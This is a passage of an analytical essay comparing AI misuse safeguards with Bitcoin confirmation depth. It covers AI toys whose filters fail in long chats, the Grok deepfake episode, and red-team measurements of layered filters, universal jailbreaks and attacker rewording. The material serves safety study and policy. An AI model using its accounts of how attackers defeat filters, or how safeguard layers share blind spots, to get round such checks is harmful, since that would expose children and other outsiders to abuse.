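The case is still relevant to misuse, because the same kinds of filter have to stop deliberate attackers. A safeguard that fails after an hour of questions from a tester would probably also fail against someone with worse motives. But a bear that passes PIRG's test might still fail against an adult looking for its weakest point, because the researchers were only imitating a curious child.

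### How closely developers check deployers

The week after FoloToy's suspension, Landymore's *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears* reported that Amazon still listed several other bears whose sellers claimed to use ChatGPT or another OpenAI model. One seller promised "100% safe content", and another offered emotional support and continuous companionship. OpenAI did not answer when asked whether it had checked them. Some of the claims to use OpenAI's models may have been false, since a seller can advertise one without having an OpenAI account.

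PIRG researchers then signed up as developers with five AI companies in March 2026 to see how a toymaker gets an account, as Landymore describes in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked how the researchers meant to use its models and whether the product was for minors. On three of the platforms, the researchers then built a chatbot that simulated a talking teddy bear, each time in under 15 minutes.

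A question on a form is a weak identity check because applicants can lie. It would at least give the developer a list of applicants who answer honestly, which it needs if it wants to watch children's products more closely than others. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the study, said she would want such a list if she ran an AI company. Asking would also make it harder for a careless deployer to claim it had never considered the question.

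OpenAI responded that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs automatic classifiers to help ensure that nobody uses its services to harm minors. The classifiers would work after sign-up, and PIRG tested only the sign-up check, so a quick sign-up does not prove that a harmful product would last long. The FoloToy case is some evidence about the later monitoring, but it involves only one deployer.

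An outright ban does not seem to work much better if no one checks compliance. Google forbids the use of its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five AI toys online that were described as running on Gemini.

### Later tests of toys

Two more rounds of testing give some idea of how common weak safeguards are among toymakers.

| Test | Toys that testers could assess | Result |
|---|---|---|
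| PIRG, November 2025 | 3 | One became sexually explicit in long conversations |
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | 3 | 27 percent of outputs were unsuitable for children |
| PIRG, November 2026 | 7 | Two gave sexually explicit answers and directions to dangerous items |

In Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), testers set up accounts for children aged 6 to 13. All three toys they tested had guardrails, including the Miko 3, which had done fairly well in PIRG's testing. The 27 percent rate of unsuitable content depends on what the testers chose to ask, so it does not measure how often an ordinary child would hear something unsuitable.

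The two toys that failed in November 2026 were a stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, marketed for children as young as three. Their filters became less reliable as the conversations went on, as Kumma's had a year earlier.

The bunny had also failed in 2025. In December of that year, Alilo said it was carrying out "a rigorous and detailed review", but PIRG judged that any changes the company had made were not enough. FoloToy and Alilo received much the same warning from the same testers, and a year later only FoloToy's toy passed. This suggests that publicity can push a deployer to act without ensuring that the fix works.

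These samples are small, and PIRG's interest in finding hazards may influence which toys it buys. NYPIRG adds that a toy can answer the same question differently each time, so each result is only a sample of what the toy might do. Toymakers are also unusual deployers. Many are small companies selling cheap gadgets through online marketplaces, while a bank that builds a chatbot for its customers has more to lose and more staff to test it. The tests show that some deployers leave out safeguards available to them or install ones that fail, but not what share of all deployers do so.

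Some sellers of AI toys seem to treat developers' age limits as a formality. In November 2026, a coalition of more than 150 child-safety groups and experts found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. One plush bunny, sold for ages three and up, offered a connection to ChatGPT, whose terms set a minimum age of 13. By giving a toy an older age setting, a seller can appear to respect the developer's limit while still selling to the parents of toddlers.

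The coalition asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys until independent tests show they are safe. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that Amazon has since removed toys from at least eight brands and now requires sellers of AI toys to get approval in advance. Walmart says it blocks internet-connected and AI toys for children that do not meet its certification requirements. California and New York have also passed temporary bans on selling certain AI toys, which take effect in early 2027.

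Retailers are not in the map of safeguards above because they control neither the model nor the toy's software. But they can keep a toy away from most buyers whichever model it runs on, whereas OpenAI could only withdraw its own model. The campaign group Fairplay welcomed Amazon's decision but noted that a few AI toys had slipped through and that Amazon had not explained how it would decide which to approve.

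## Who is harmed when a safeguard is missing

A jeweller who hands over a watch before a Bitcoin payment has enough confirmations loses the watch if the payment is reversed. When the filters on FoloToy's Kumma bear failed, the risk fell on the children who talked to it, and FoloToy lost little until PIRG published its findings. Who bears the loss is the largest difference between the two systems, because it affects whether the person who sets the level of protection has a reason to set it well.

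### Costs that fall on someone else

An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people who had no part in making it. Factory smoke is the usual example. The owner saves money by not fitting a chimney filter, and the neighbours breathe the smoke.

Suppose a thief with 10 percent of the mining power tries to steal a 5,000-dollar watch from a jeweller. If the jeweller waits for two confirmations, the attempt costs the jeweller 280 dollars on average. Waiting for six confirmations reduces that to 3 dollars. The jeweller has to decide whether saving 277 dollars per attempted theft is worth asking every customer to wait another forty minutes. Theft and the loss of impatient customers both affect the jeweller's own income.

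Suppose a filter would cost a deployer $10,000 a year and prevent $100,000 in harm to strangers. If the deployer expects to lose only 5 percent of that amount through lawsuits and lost business, the filter would save it $5,000. The deployer would make more money by leaving the filter out, even though strangers would lose ten times what the filter costs.

Georghiades and colleagues worry that recipients will make mistakes, many of which a wallet with a safe default can correct. The deployer in this example has made no mistake. Better information about the risk to strangers would not change its decision unless it cared about them or expected to bear more of the consequences.

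### How recipients affect one another

Bitcoin recipients can harm others too, because a careless seller adds to the prize for an attack on everyone paid in the same blocks.

Suppose a thief pays the jeweller and a careless coin dealer in the same block. The dealer ships after one confirmation, while the jeweller waits for six. If the thief publishes a longer branch as soon as the dealer ships, the jeweller sees the payment disappear and keeps the watch. To rob both, the thief has to keep the branch secret until the sixth confirmation and still make it longer than the public one. A thief with 10 percent of the mining power has a 0.06 percent chance of doing this, however careless the dealer is.

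The dealer's carelessness can therefore make attempts more frequent without making each one more likely to succeed against the jeweller. If there were ten times as many attempts, the jeweller could more than offset the extra risk by waiting for three more blocks. This works only against an attacker with a minority of the mining power. A majority attacker who finds enough careless sellers to pay for a long attack can also rob careful ones.

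An attack also harms miners, who lose the rewards and fees from the blocks it erases. After a six-confirmation wait, an attack has to erase six blocks, which were worth about 1.1 million dollars in rewards and fees at late-November 2026 prices, more than 200 times the price of the watch. Nobody would mount such an attack for one watch, but the recipient's loss can be a small part of the total. Miners at least chose to enter the business and earn money from it.

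An exchange's customers are closer to bystanders. The exchange chooses the confirmation depth, but it holds its customers' coins. It can cover a small theft from its profits, but a theft large enough to bankrupt it would leave customers unpaid. They chose the exchange, but few could judge whether its confirmation depths were safe.

### What deployers stand to lose

Deployers suffer some of the harm when their safeguards fail, as FoloToy did. Victims can sue them, regulators can fine them, and customers can leave. A well-known bank may worry more about a scandal than about the price of a filter.

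These penalties depend on someone discovering the harm and tracing it to the deployer. A jeweller knows about a double-spend as soon as the payment disappears, but a woman whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic image may not find out for months. Even then, the image may not show which service produced it.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, who appeared in such material or whose names the sites associated with it. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Twenty-two members had pages on "gateway" sites, which put a link to an AI undressing tool next to the person's biography or portrait.

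According to Shultz and colleagues, European rules rely on victims to find and report these images, and the strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore, whose operators have little reputation to protect and may be hard to sue. The threat of penalties is therefore weakest for some of the deployers most likely to cause harm, and people who run sites for undressing people in photographs have no wish to prevent misuse.

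### The attacker chooses the target

Economists have studied protections that are only as good as their worst part. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, defined the weakest-link rule, under which everyone's protection equals the smallest amount any one person provides. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied this rule to computer systems and illustrated it with a city wall, where raising the rest of the wall does not help if attackers can climb over the lowest point.

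In Varian's model, each party i chooses an effort xᵢ, pays cᵢ for each unit of it, and gains vᵢ if the system works. With two parties, party 1's expected payoff is

P(min(x₁, x₂)) × v₁ − c₁x₁

where P is the probability that the system works. Party 1 gains nothing by making more effort than party 2, so it matches party 2's effort or stops earlier, at the point where another unit would cost more than it was worth. The party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost therefore sets the level for everyone.

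For example, suppose P(x) = 1 − e^(−x). Each party would then choose a failure probability of c/v. For nine firms that would bear the full harm of a failure, c/v is 1 percent. A tenth firm has the same costs but would bear only a twentieth of the harm, so its ratio is 20 percent. If all ten guard the same wall, it fails one time in five, and extra effort by the other nine would be wasted.

Varian finds that when effort is more burdensome for some parties than for others, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more parties join, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom effort is very burdensome. If all the parties are identical, adding more does not change the system's reliability.

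AI deployers can form a weakest link because an attacker needs only one of them. Suppose 500 deployers offer interchangeable services, and each independently omits a certain safeguard with a probability of 1 percent. The chance that all 500 apply it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 500 times, or 0.7 percent. The chance that at least one omits it is therefore

1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3 percent

| Interchangeable deployers | At least one gap if each omits the safeguard 1% of the time | At least one gap if each omits it 0.1% of the time |
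|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 39.4% |

For the chance that at least one of 500 deployers omits the safeguard to be below 1 percent, each could omit it only about once in 50,000 times. That is a very high standard for such a varied group. Williams and colleagues note that the businesses and people who modify AI models range from individuals to large corporations, and that the group is likely to keep growing.

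Likewise, if 500 Bitcoin sellers each have a 1 percent chance of releasing goods too early, at least one almost certainly will, and a thief may find that seller. But the thief gets only that seller's goods, so each seller's risk depends mainly on its own 1 percent chance. The person in the photograph faces the 99.3 percent chance that at least one of the 500 deployers lacks the safeguard, because a single such deployer is enough to produce the image. She has no setting of her own to adjust.

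### When other deployers' care still helps

The 99.3 percent figure applies only if any of the 500 deployers would suit someone trying to misuse the model. An online shop's chatbot cannot edit photographs, even if its filters are poor. If only 20 of the deployers offer image editing, the chance that at least one of those 20 lacks the safeguard is 18 percent.

It also assumes that deployers fail independently. If all 500 copied the same default settings, and those settings had a 1 percent chance of leaving the safeguard out, the chance of finding a gap would be 1 percent, but any gap would affect every service at once.

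An attacker also has to find a deployer that lacks the safeguard. If five of 500 deployers lack it, an attacker who tried deployers in random order would need about 84 attempts on average. Identity checks and fees would make that search slow and risky, although attackers can shorten it for one another by sharing what they find.

A gap left by a careless deployer of a hosted model can be exploited only until the developer notices and closes it or cuts off the deployer's access. An attacker who can run a copy of an open-weight model does not need a careless deployer, which raises the chance of a gap from 99.3 percent to 100 percent.

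Even when one deployer lacks a safeguard, the other deployers' safeguards may reduce the total harm. Many people who would misuse a tool on their phone will not search for an obscure website or install a model. Weakest-link reasoning applies to a determined attacker who needs to succeed only once. For casual misuse, the number of people a careless deployer reaches also matters.

### The Grok images

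In late December 2025, people began using the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. xAI develops Grok, and X Corp. offers it on the social network X, which X Corp. runs. xAI also operates a separate Grok app and the @Grok account that replies to people on X. The two companies have had the same parent since March 2025, so the developer and the deployer belonged to one corporate group, unlike OpenAI and FoloToy.

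The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses. In July 2025, xAI gave Grok an image model that better preserved a person's likeness. On 23 and 24 December, it added a button that let people edit images posted on X, including other users' pictures. When someone made a request to @Grok in a public thread, the result appeared in that thread.

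The companies told the commissioner that they began investigating on 28 December. They blocked such requests to @Grok only on 8 January, and in the other versions of Grok only on 14 January. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. Another estimate for much the same period was 1.8 million. The commissioner did not endorse a number, but concluded that the services contained sexual images of children and intimate images of people who had not consented. If either estimate is roughly right, Grok made well over a million sexualised images after the companies knew of the problem.

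Grok had some safeguards before the scandal, including filters and rules against sexualising children. In an earlier risk assessment, xAI had considered that people might use Grok for sexual exploitation. One of its responses was to limit what people could do without logging in, so that it could usually trace misuse to an account and ban it. This might deter a few repeat offenders. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that xAI had not considered that large numbers of users might make sexually exploitative images, and had rated the risk of such images occasionally appearing as "low".

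Both companies placed the main responsibility on users. In early January, X warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The companies later told the Canadian commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. They argued that they did not need the pictured person's consent because the user who typed the request, not the company, was using that person's information.

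The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this argument. Users supplied the photographs and requests, but the companies built the tool, hosted it and offered it as part of a business. The commissioner found that both companies had broken the law by using people's images without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The commissioner thought strong safeguards before launch could probably have prevented the harm at comparable cost, while still letting people edit ordinary pictures.

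The companies disagreed with these conclusions and said they were taking all reasonable steps. They refused to suspend the image tool but agreed to outside audits. When the findings came out in June 2026, the commissioner still considered the complaint unresolved because the companies had not shown that their new safeguards worked. In a news release, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) noted that Canadian law gives the office no power to issue orders.

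Other regulators had not yet decided. In October, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, still listed its case as open on its page *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), with no finding on whether X had broken the law. In December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) described the European Commission's investigation as undecided too.

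Grok is a hard case for the view that harm arises mainly because developers and deployers leave safeguards to each other. One group controlled the model, the app and the social network, so separate businesses did not have to coordinate. The externality remained because the people in the pictures were outsiders, many of whom may never have used Grok.

It is less clear why the safeguards were so weak. The Canadian findings are consistent with a failure to foresee what users would do. Vergnolle argues instead that the guardrails were missing "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She reports, citing internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and she found that none of X's three annual risk reports to the EU assessed Grok. Both explanations may be partly right, because a company that expected to pay for the harm would have had more reason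 to look for it.

The group also faced some of the cost. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which took over the two companies' parent in February, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than 460 million euros. That would be about 150 euros for each of 3 million images. SpaceX may not have paid any of this, and the sum may cover other claims. Clubic also cites a *Wired* investigation that found dozens of sexual deepfakes on Grok's website in June. Guides to bypassing the new restrictions were circulating publicly.

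The episode also shows why a large deployer's safeguards matter even when worse services exist. Undressing apps had been available for years before Grok added its button, but the button gave the same ability to the users of a large social network. They could use it without looking for a specialist site and could publish the results where the victim's friends and colleagues might see them.

### Losses that money can repair

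A double-spend causes a loss of known size. If an insurer pays the jeweller 5,000 dollars, the jeweller can buy another watch and be roughly where they started. The thief may never return the money, but someone else can cover the loss.

Money does less to repair the harm to a person shown in a sexualised deepfake. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists damage to reputation, psychological harm, blackmail and lost jobs among the risks. A court can award lost wages, but it cannot make colleagues forget the image or retrieve every copy. Shultz and colleagues found search results for 26 members of the European Parliament from sites that had gone offline, so traces can remain even after a successful takedown.

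Some harm from AI misuse can be repaired, as when a bank refunds money that a criminal stole by using a chatbot to commit fraud. A Bitcoin double-spend could also do permanent harm if it bankrupts a small business whose owner never recovers. But a recipient who waits for confirmations is protecting a payment, and can directly lose no more than its value. The harm from AI misuse has no such limit. Williams and colleagues include bioterrorism among the possible results, and people killed in an attack cannot be compensated.

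This affects how safely people can learn from failure. An exchange can start with a short wait and adjust it after losing money, as long as the loss is small enough to survive. A deployer that waits for the first serious misuse before adding a filter also learns from failure, but the misuse harms someone else. The restrictions of January 2026 came too late for the people in the Grok images.

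## What each further safeguard buys

A jeweller who waits for one more block can calculate how much safer the payment becomes, if the attacker's share of the mining power is known and below one half. AI companies also combine protections. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the company's mix of alignment training, isolated test environments, blocking and monitoring as defence in depth. But a deployer with two filters in place has no known formula for calculating how much risk a third would remove.

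### A model of layered safeguards

Suppose a deployer protects a model with several safeguards, each of which can block a request on its own and misses one attack in ten. If the misses were independent, 1 percent of attacks would get past two safeguards and 0.1 percent past three. Each safeguard would cut the risk tenfold, much as each Bitcoin confirmation cuts the risk of a reversed payment by a roughly constant factor.

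Some attacks, however, may defeat every layer at once. Call the chance of this c. For all other attacks, let m be the chance that a given layer misses and n the number of layers. The overall risk is then

P = c + (1 − c)m^n

The table uses a miss rate m of 10 percent.

| Layers | Risk if c is 0 | Risk if c is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.01% |

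With c at 5 percent, three layers leave a risk of about 5.1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and a hundred layers would still leave 5 percent. The deployer would gain more by lowering c, perhaps with a safeguard that works on a different principle. The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, and the model is crude because it keeps c fixed however many layers the deployer adds.

A more general formula uses the correlation between two layers, ρ, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that both miss the same input as

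m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If each of two layers misses 10 percent of attacks, both miss the same 1 percent when the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0, but 5.5 percent when ρ is 0.5. The right-hand column of the table corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3, so even a moderate overlap removes most of the benefit calculated by multiplying the miss rates.

### Seven safeguards around one model

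Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the overlap on Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023. They put seven safeguards around it and used an automated attacker to try to make it answer 100 harmful requests. The attacker had information about which safeguards were in place. The researchers also sent the model harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
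|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Best single safeguard, apart from the guard model | 65% | 20% |
| All six apart from the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

The guard model, a separate AI model that checks both requests and replies, accounted for nearly all the reduction in successful attacks. Adding the other six safeguards lowered the attack success rate from 3.0 to 2.3 percent, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and more than tripled the refusals of harmless requests. Ordinary customers would see fewer refusals than the test did, since most of their requests look nothing like an attack.

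Without the guard model, six layers together did better than the best of them alone, but by less than separate tests had suggested. When the attacker faced the layers separately, 47 percent of the requests got past every one of the six, but 57 percent got through when the layers were combined. None of the four pairs that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did better than its stronger member.

The evidence that the filters share blind spots because they work in similar ways is weaker than it looks. No pair of safeguards failed together clearly more often than two separate runs of the same attack succeeded together against the unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard is in place. Controlling for this removed 71 percent of the correlation among the six weaker safeguards, but only 34 percent on a second model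 that refused more readily. Both models are old and small, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

### Attackers who adapt and retry

A safeguard's miss rate also depends on the attacker. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, one filter blocked every attack of one type and none of another. The guard model let through 3 percent of the first automated attacker's attempts but 19 percent of a second's, although the second had only a thirtieth of the search budget. So a deployer can't look up a single value of m for a filter and multiply by it.

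An attacker can also keep trying. For chemical weapons, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the testing company Gray Swan puts the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards at 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made twenty would have a 25 percent chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and a 69 percent chance against the second. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a developer may close the account.

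A double-spender can try again too, but each failure is expensive. An attacker with a tenth of the mining power who loses a six-block race forgoes about 2 BTC from honest mining, worth roughly 125,000 dollars at late-November 2026 prices. Such an attacker would need about 1,700 attempts on average to succeed once. Someone whose chatbot request fails loses almost nothing unless somebody notices it.

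There is also no agreed measure of an AI attacker's skill to replace q. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses expert working time. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. AISI's testers needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (an attack that works on a wide range of forbidden requests) for one system and more than seven hours for the other. The research organisation FAR.AI instead estimates the cost in dollars. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), attackers could reliably break xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under 300 dollars each, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

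These measures show that some systems are much harder to attack than others, but nobody can convert seven hours of expert work into a dollar price or a probability of success per attempt. AISI also found that a model's general ability explained less than 10 percent of the variation in its resistance to attack. The effort the developer had put into defending it mattered more. A deployer therefore can't assume that a more capable model needs fewer additional safeguards.

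### Four generations of one developer's filters

The best public figures on a commercial system come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked paid testers to find attacks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight.

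| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Test queries | Found per 1,000 queries | Customer traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and replies | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
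| Internal probe, then probe and filter combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The third system's extra layer made it cheaper to run but no harder to break than the second. Its cheap first filter only selects which conversations the stronger filter will check, so an attack that the first filter misses never reaches the second. If each missed one attack in ten, the pair would miss 19 percent, not 1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues guarded against this by making the first filter very sensitive.

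The fourth system uses a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity while the model writes. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and found one high-risk vulnerability. None of them found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail.

The trend is encouraging, though the counts are small. If the fourth system had been as weak as the first, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. Paid testers can also miss what a specialist would find. None of them found an attack on the third system that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail, but experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had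 tested by the time of its report, which means that c in the simple model was above zero for all of them.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the errors of a probe and a separate filter were more independent than those of two separate filters, and that the mixed pair stopped more attacks. This seems to conflict with Alotaibi and Ahmed, who could not trace any overlap to the choice of mechanisms. The results may differ because Cunningham and colleagues compared errors on about 7,000 conversations from earlier tests, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker adjusted to each safeguard. One of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 89 percent of harmful requests in plain wording and none after the attacker reworded them. Combining different kinds of safeguards probably helps most against attackers who have not yet studied the combination.

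### The floor under a Bitcoin payment

The comparison so far favours Bitcoin partly because it assumes that the recipient knows the attacker's share of mining power. An attacker with at least half the power succeeds at any confirmation depth. Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the attacker has that much power and a 99 percent chance that the attacker has 10 percent. The table applies Rosenfeld's probabilities to this case.

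| Confirmations | Attacker certainly has 10% | 1% chance of a majority, otherwise 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| 4 | 0.55% | 1.5% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 1.06% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

The right-hand column levels off at 1 percent, just as the risk in the layered model levels off at 5 percent. The formula is the same, with the chance of a majority attacker in place of c.

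Uncertainty about weaker attackers also flattens the curve. If there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker has 40 percent of the mining power and a 95 percent chance that it has 10 percent, the risk is 2.5 percent after six confirmations and still 1.9 percent after ten. The four extra blocks remove about a quarter of the risk, whereas they would cut it about 75-fold if the attacker were certain to have 10 percent. A strong attacker makes every confirmation less useful, just as an easy request makes every filter less useful.

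The two systems therefore differ less than the exponential formula implies, but they still differ. A Bitcoin recipient can calculate how much protection another block adds against each possible attacker, and only has to guess how likely each attacker is. A deployer has to guess that and how well the safeguards would work against each one.

The floors also behave differently. A majority attacker must pay for computing power in every attack, so a longer wait still makes the theft more expensive. Someone who discovers a universal jailbreak can share it with thousands of others for free, which quickly raises c. On a hosted model, the developer can lower c again by blocking that jailbreak, whereas Bitcoin's recipients have no similar way to lower their floor.

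### Removing the dangerous ability

Filters and refusals leave the dangerous ability inside the model, so an attacker who defeats them all can use all of it. Fortune (2026) reports that the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after Amazon researchers got past Fable's guardrails and exposed Mythos's hacking abilities. A developer can instead remove the ability or restrict who gets it. Either step corresponds to the miners' cap on the value in each block.

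The Chinese company Moonshot tried removal with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the exercises used for reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for completing tasks. It kept the general coding material. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

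Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. Each model had three attempts per task to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

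Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that removing cyber material from the model's training doubled the share of tasks it failed, but it still solved about nine tenths of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. Other training had raised the score by 57 points since K3, and the removal lowered it by fewer than ten.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, attributes the limited effect to how the model learns to hack. Moonshot had traced the skill to security content scattered through general training data and to security tasks among the exercises. Maier writes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, although giving it security tasks seems fairly close to that. Someone who can repair a software flaw also knows much of how to exploit it, so if a developer keeps the general coding material, the model probably keeps much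 of its hacking skill too.

Removing harmful training data might work better for abilities that depend on specialised facts. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, trained on filtered data, stayed below the High risk level even after hostile retraining. AISI saw early evidence that removing certain harmful sources can keep a model from learning a dangerous ability without damaging useful ones, but said it was unclear how precise or effective the method is in practice.

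Unlike removal, the value cap also has a target. Georghiades and colleagues set the cap at the point where an attack stops being profitable, and a smaller reduction may achieve little. With their 2023 figures, cutting the value of an average block by the same proportion as Kimi's score fell would have left 694 BTC, still above the 680 BTC that is safe against an attacker with 26 percent of the mining power. Nobody has calculated the score at which hacking with an AI model stops being worthwhile, and that score would vary by victim.

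### Adding the ability back

A thief can get around a cap on each block by spreading payments over several blocks. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has more options. They can retrain it on the missing material, much of which is public for software flaws, give it relevant documents while it works, or use another model for the parts of a task it handles badly. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek's model was already better at this test.

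Refusals are easier to undo because the model still has the ability. If the developer never taught it, the attacker has to, which takes data, computing power and some expertise. How much of each depends on what the developer left in, and Kimi's 81 percent suggests that a hacker would have little to add.

The Kimi models may also show how quickly a gap in training can close. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored K3 at 32 percent on ExploitBench, another test of writing attacks, though K3 did much better on general tests. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned largely from outputs of Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests, so few examples of hacking reached K3's training data. A US official has accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's model in this way. If the explanation is right, the gap lasted only one generation, since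 K3.1 Pro reached 81 percent a few months later even after deliberate cuts.

### Vetted access and the cost to legitimate users

Removing an ability from K3.1 Pro removes it for every user, including defenders. A company needs the same skill as criminals to find flaws in its own software before they do. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help more organisations inspect their software, including old systems that receive little attention.

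Filters can be more selective. Anthropic's fourth system refused 0.05 percent of customer traffic because it covers a narrow group of subjects with few everyday uses. Hacking is harder to separate from ordinary work, and AISI notes that categories of misuse with fewer harmless applications may be easier to defend. A developer that tunes its filters only to stop attacks can end up refusing most harmless requests, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven layers did. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that measures both how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and whether it answers harmless ones.

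With vetted access, the developer keeps the ability in the model but offers it only to users it has checked. According to Fortune, the US government at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected trusted partners. An identity check can fail, but for different reasons than a filter, so it may stop some attacks that would defeat every filter at once. If it kept out nine in ten attackers regardless of their technical skill, the 5.1 percent risk in the layered model would fall to about 0.5 percent. Bitfinex applied the same principle when it gave verified customers shorter waits.

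Vetting shuts out some legitimate users. A large bank can prove who it is and why it wants to test its own network, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find that harder, even though the software may need the help more. Vetting also works only on a hosted model, because anyone who receives the weights can pass them on.

Even good vetting gives only temporary protection if another developer releases a comparable open-weight model. AISI expects the cost of reaching any given level of ability to keep falling, so restrictions can delay wide access to a dangerous ability but probably not prevent it. The delay is still useful if defenders can use the restricted model to repair their software before attackers get an equivalent. A developer can also widen restricted access later but cannot take back published weights.

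## Arguments for placing the burden on developers, deployers or both

A developer can retrain a hosted model or filter all of its traffic, while a deployer knows what its product is for and who uses it. Lawyers and economists who study accidents have long asked which of two such parties should pay when something goes wrong.

### The least-cost avoider

The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) trace the idea to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in 1970 that accident law should keep the total cost of accidents low, including the harm, the precautions, and the expense of running courts and insurance. If the parties could bargain in advance, the one with the cheapest precaution would take it. Strangers rarely can bargain, so Calabresi wanted courts to place the loss on that party. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972),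 in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, asked the slightly different question of who is better placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it.

A jeweller selling a watch for bitcoin can probably prevent a double-spend by a weak attacker more easily than anyone else. The jeweller knows the price of the watch and can wait another forty minutes for more confirmations, whereas a cap on the value of each block would delay other people's payments.

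For AI, who should bear the burden can depend on the type of misuse. In this invented example, one developer serves 200 deployers, and criminals misuse the model in two ways. Some write ransomware with any product they can find. Others advertise flats they don't own, using software that one deployer makes for letting agents. Each measure in the table would completely stop the misuse it targets.

| Misuse | Yearly harm if nobody acts | Cost if the developer prevents it | Cost if deployers prevent it |
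|---|---|---|---|
| Writing ransomware | $20 million | $2 million for one filter | $10 million for 200 filters |
| Advertising someone else's flat | $300,000 | $400,000 to obtain and check property records | $30,000, because the deployer already holds them |

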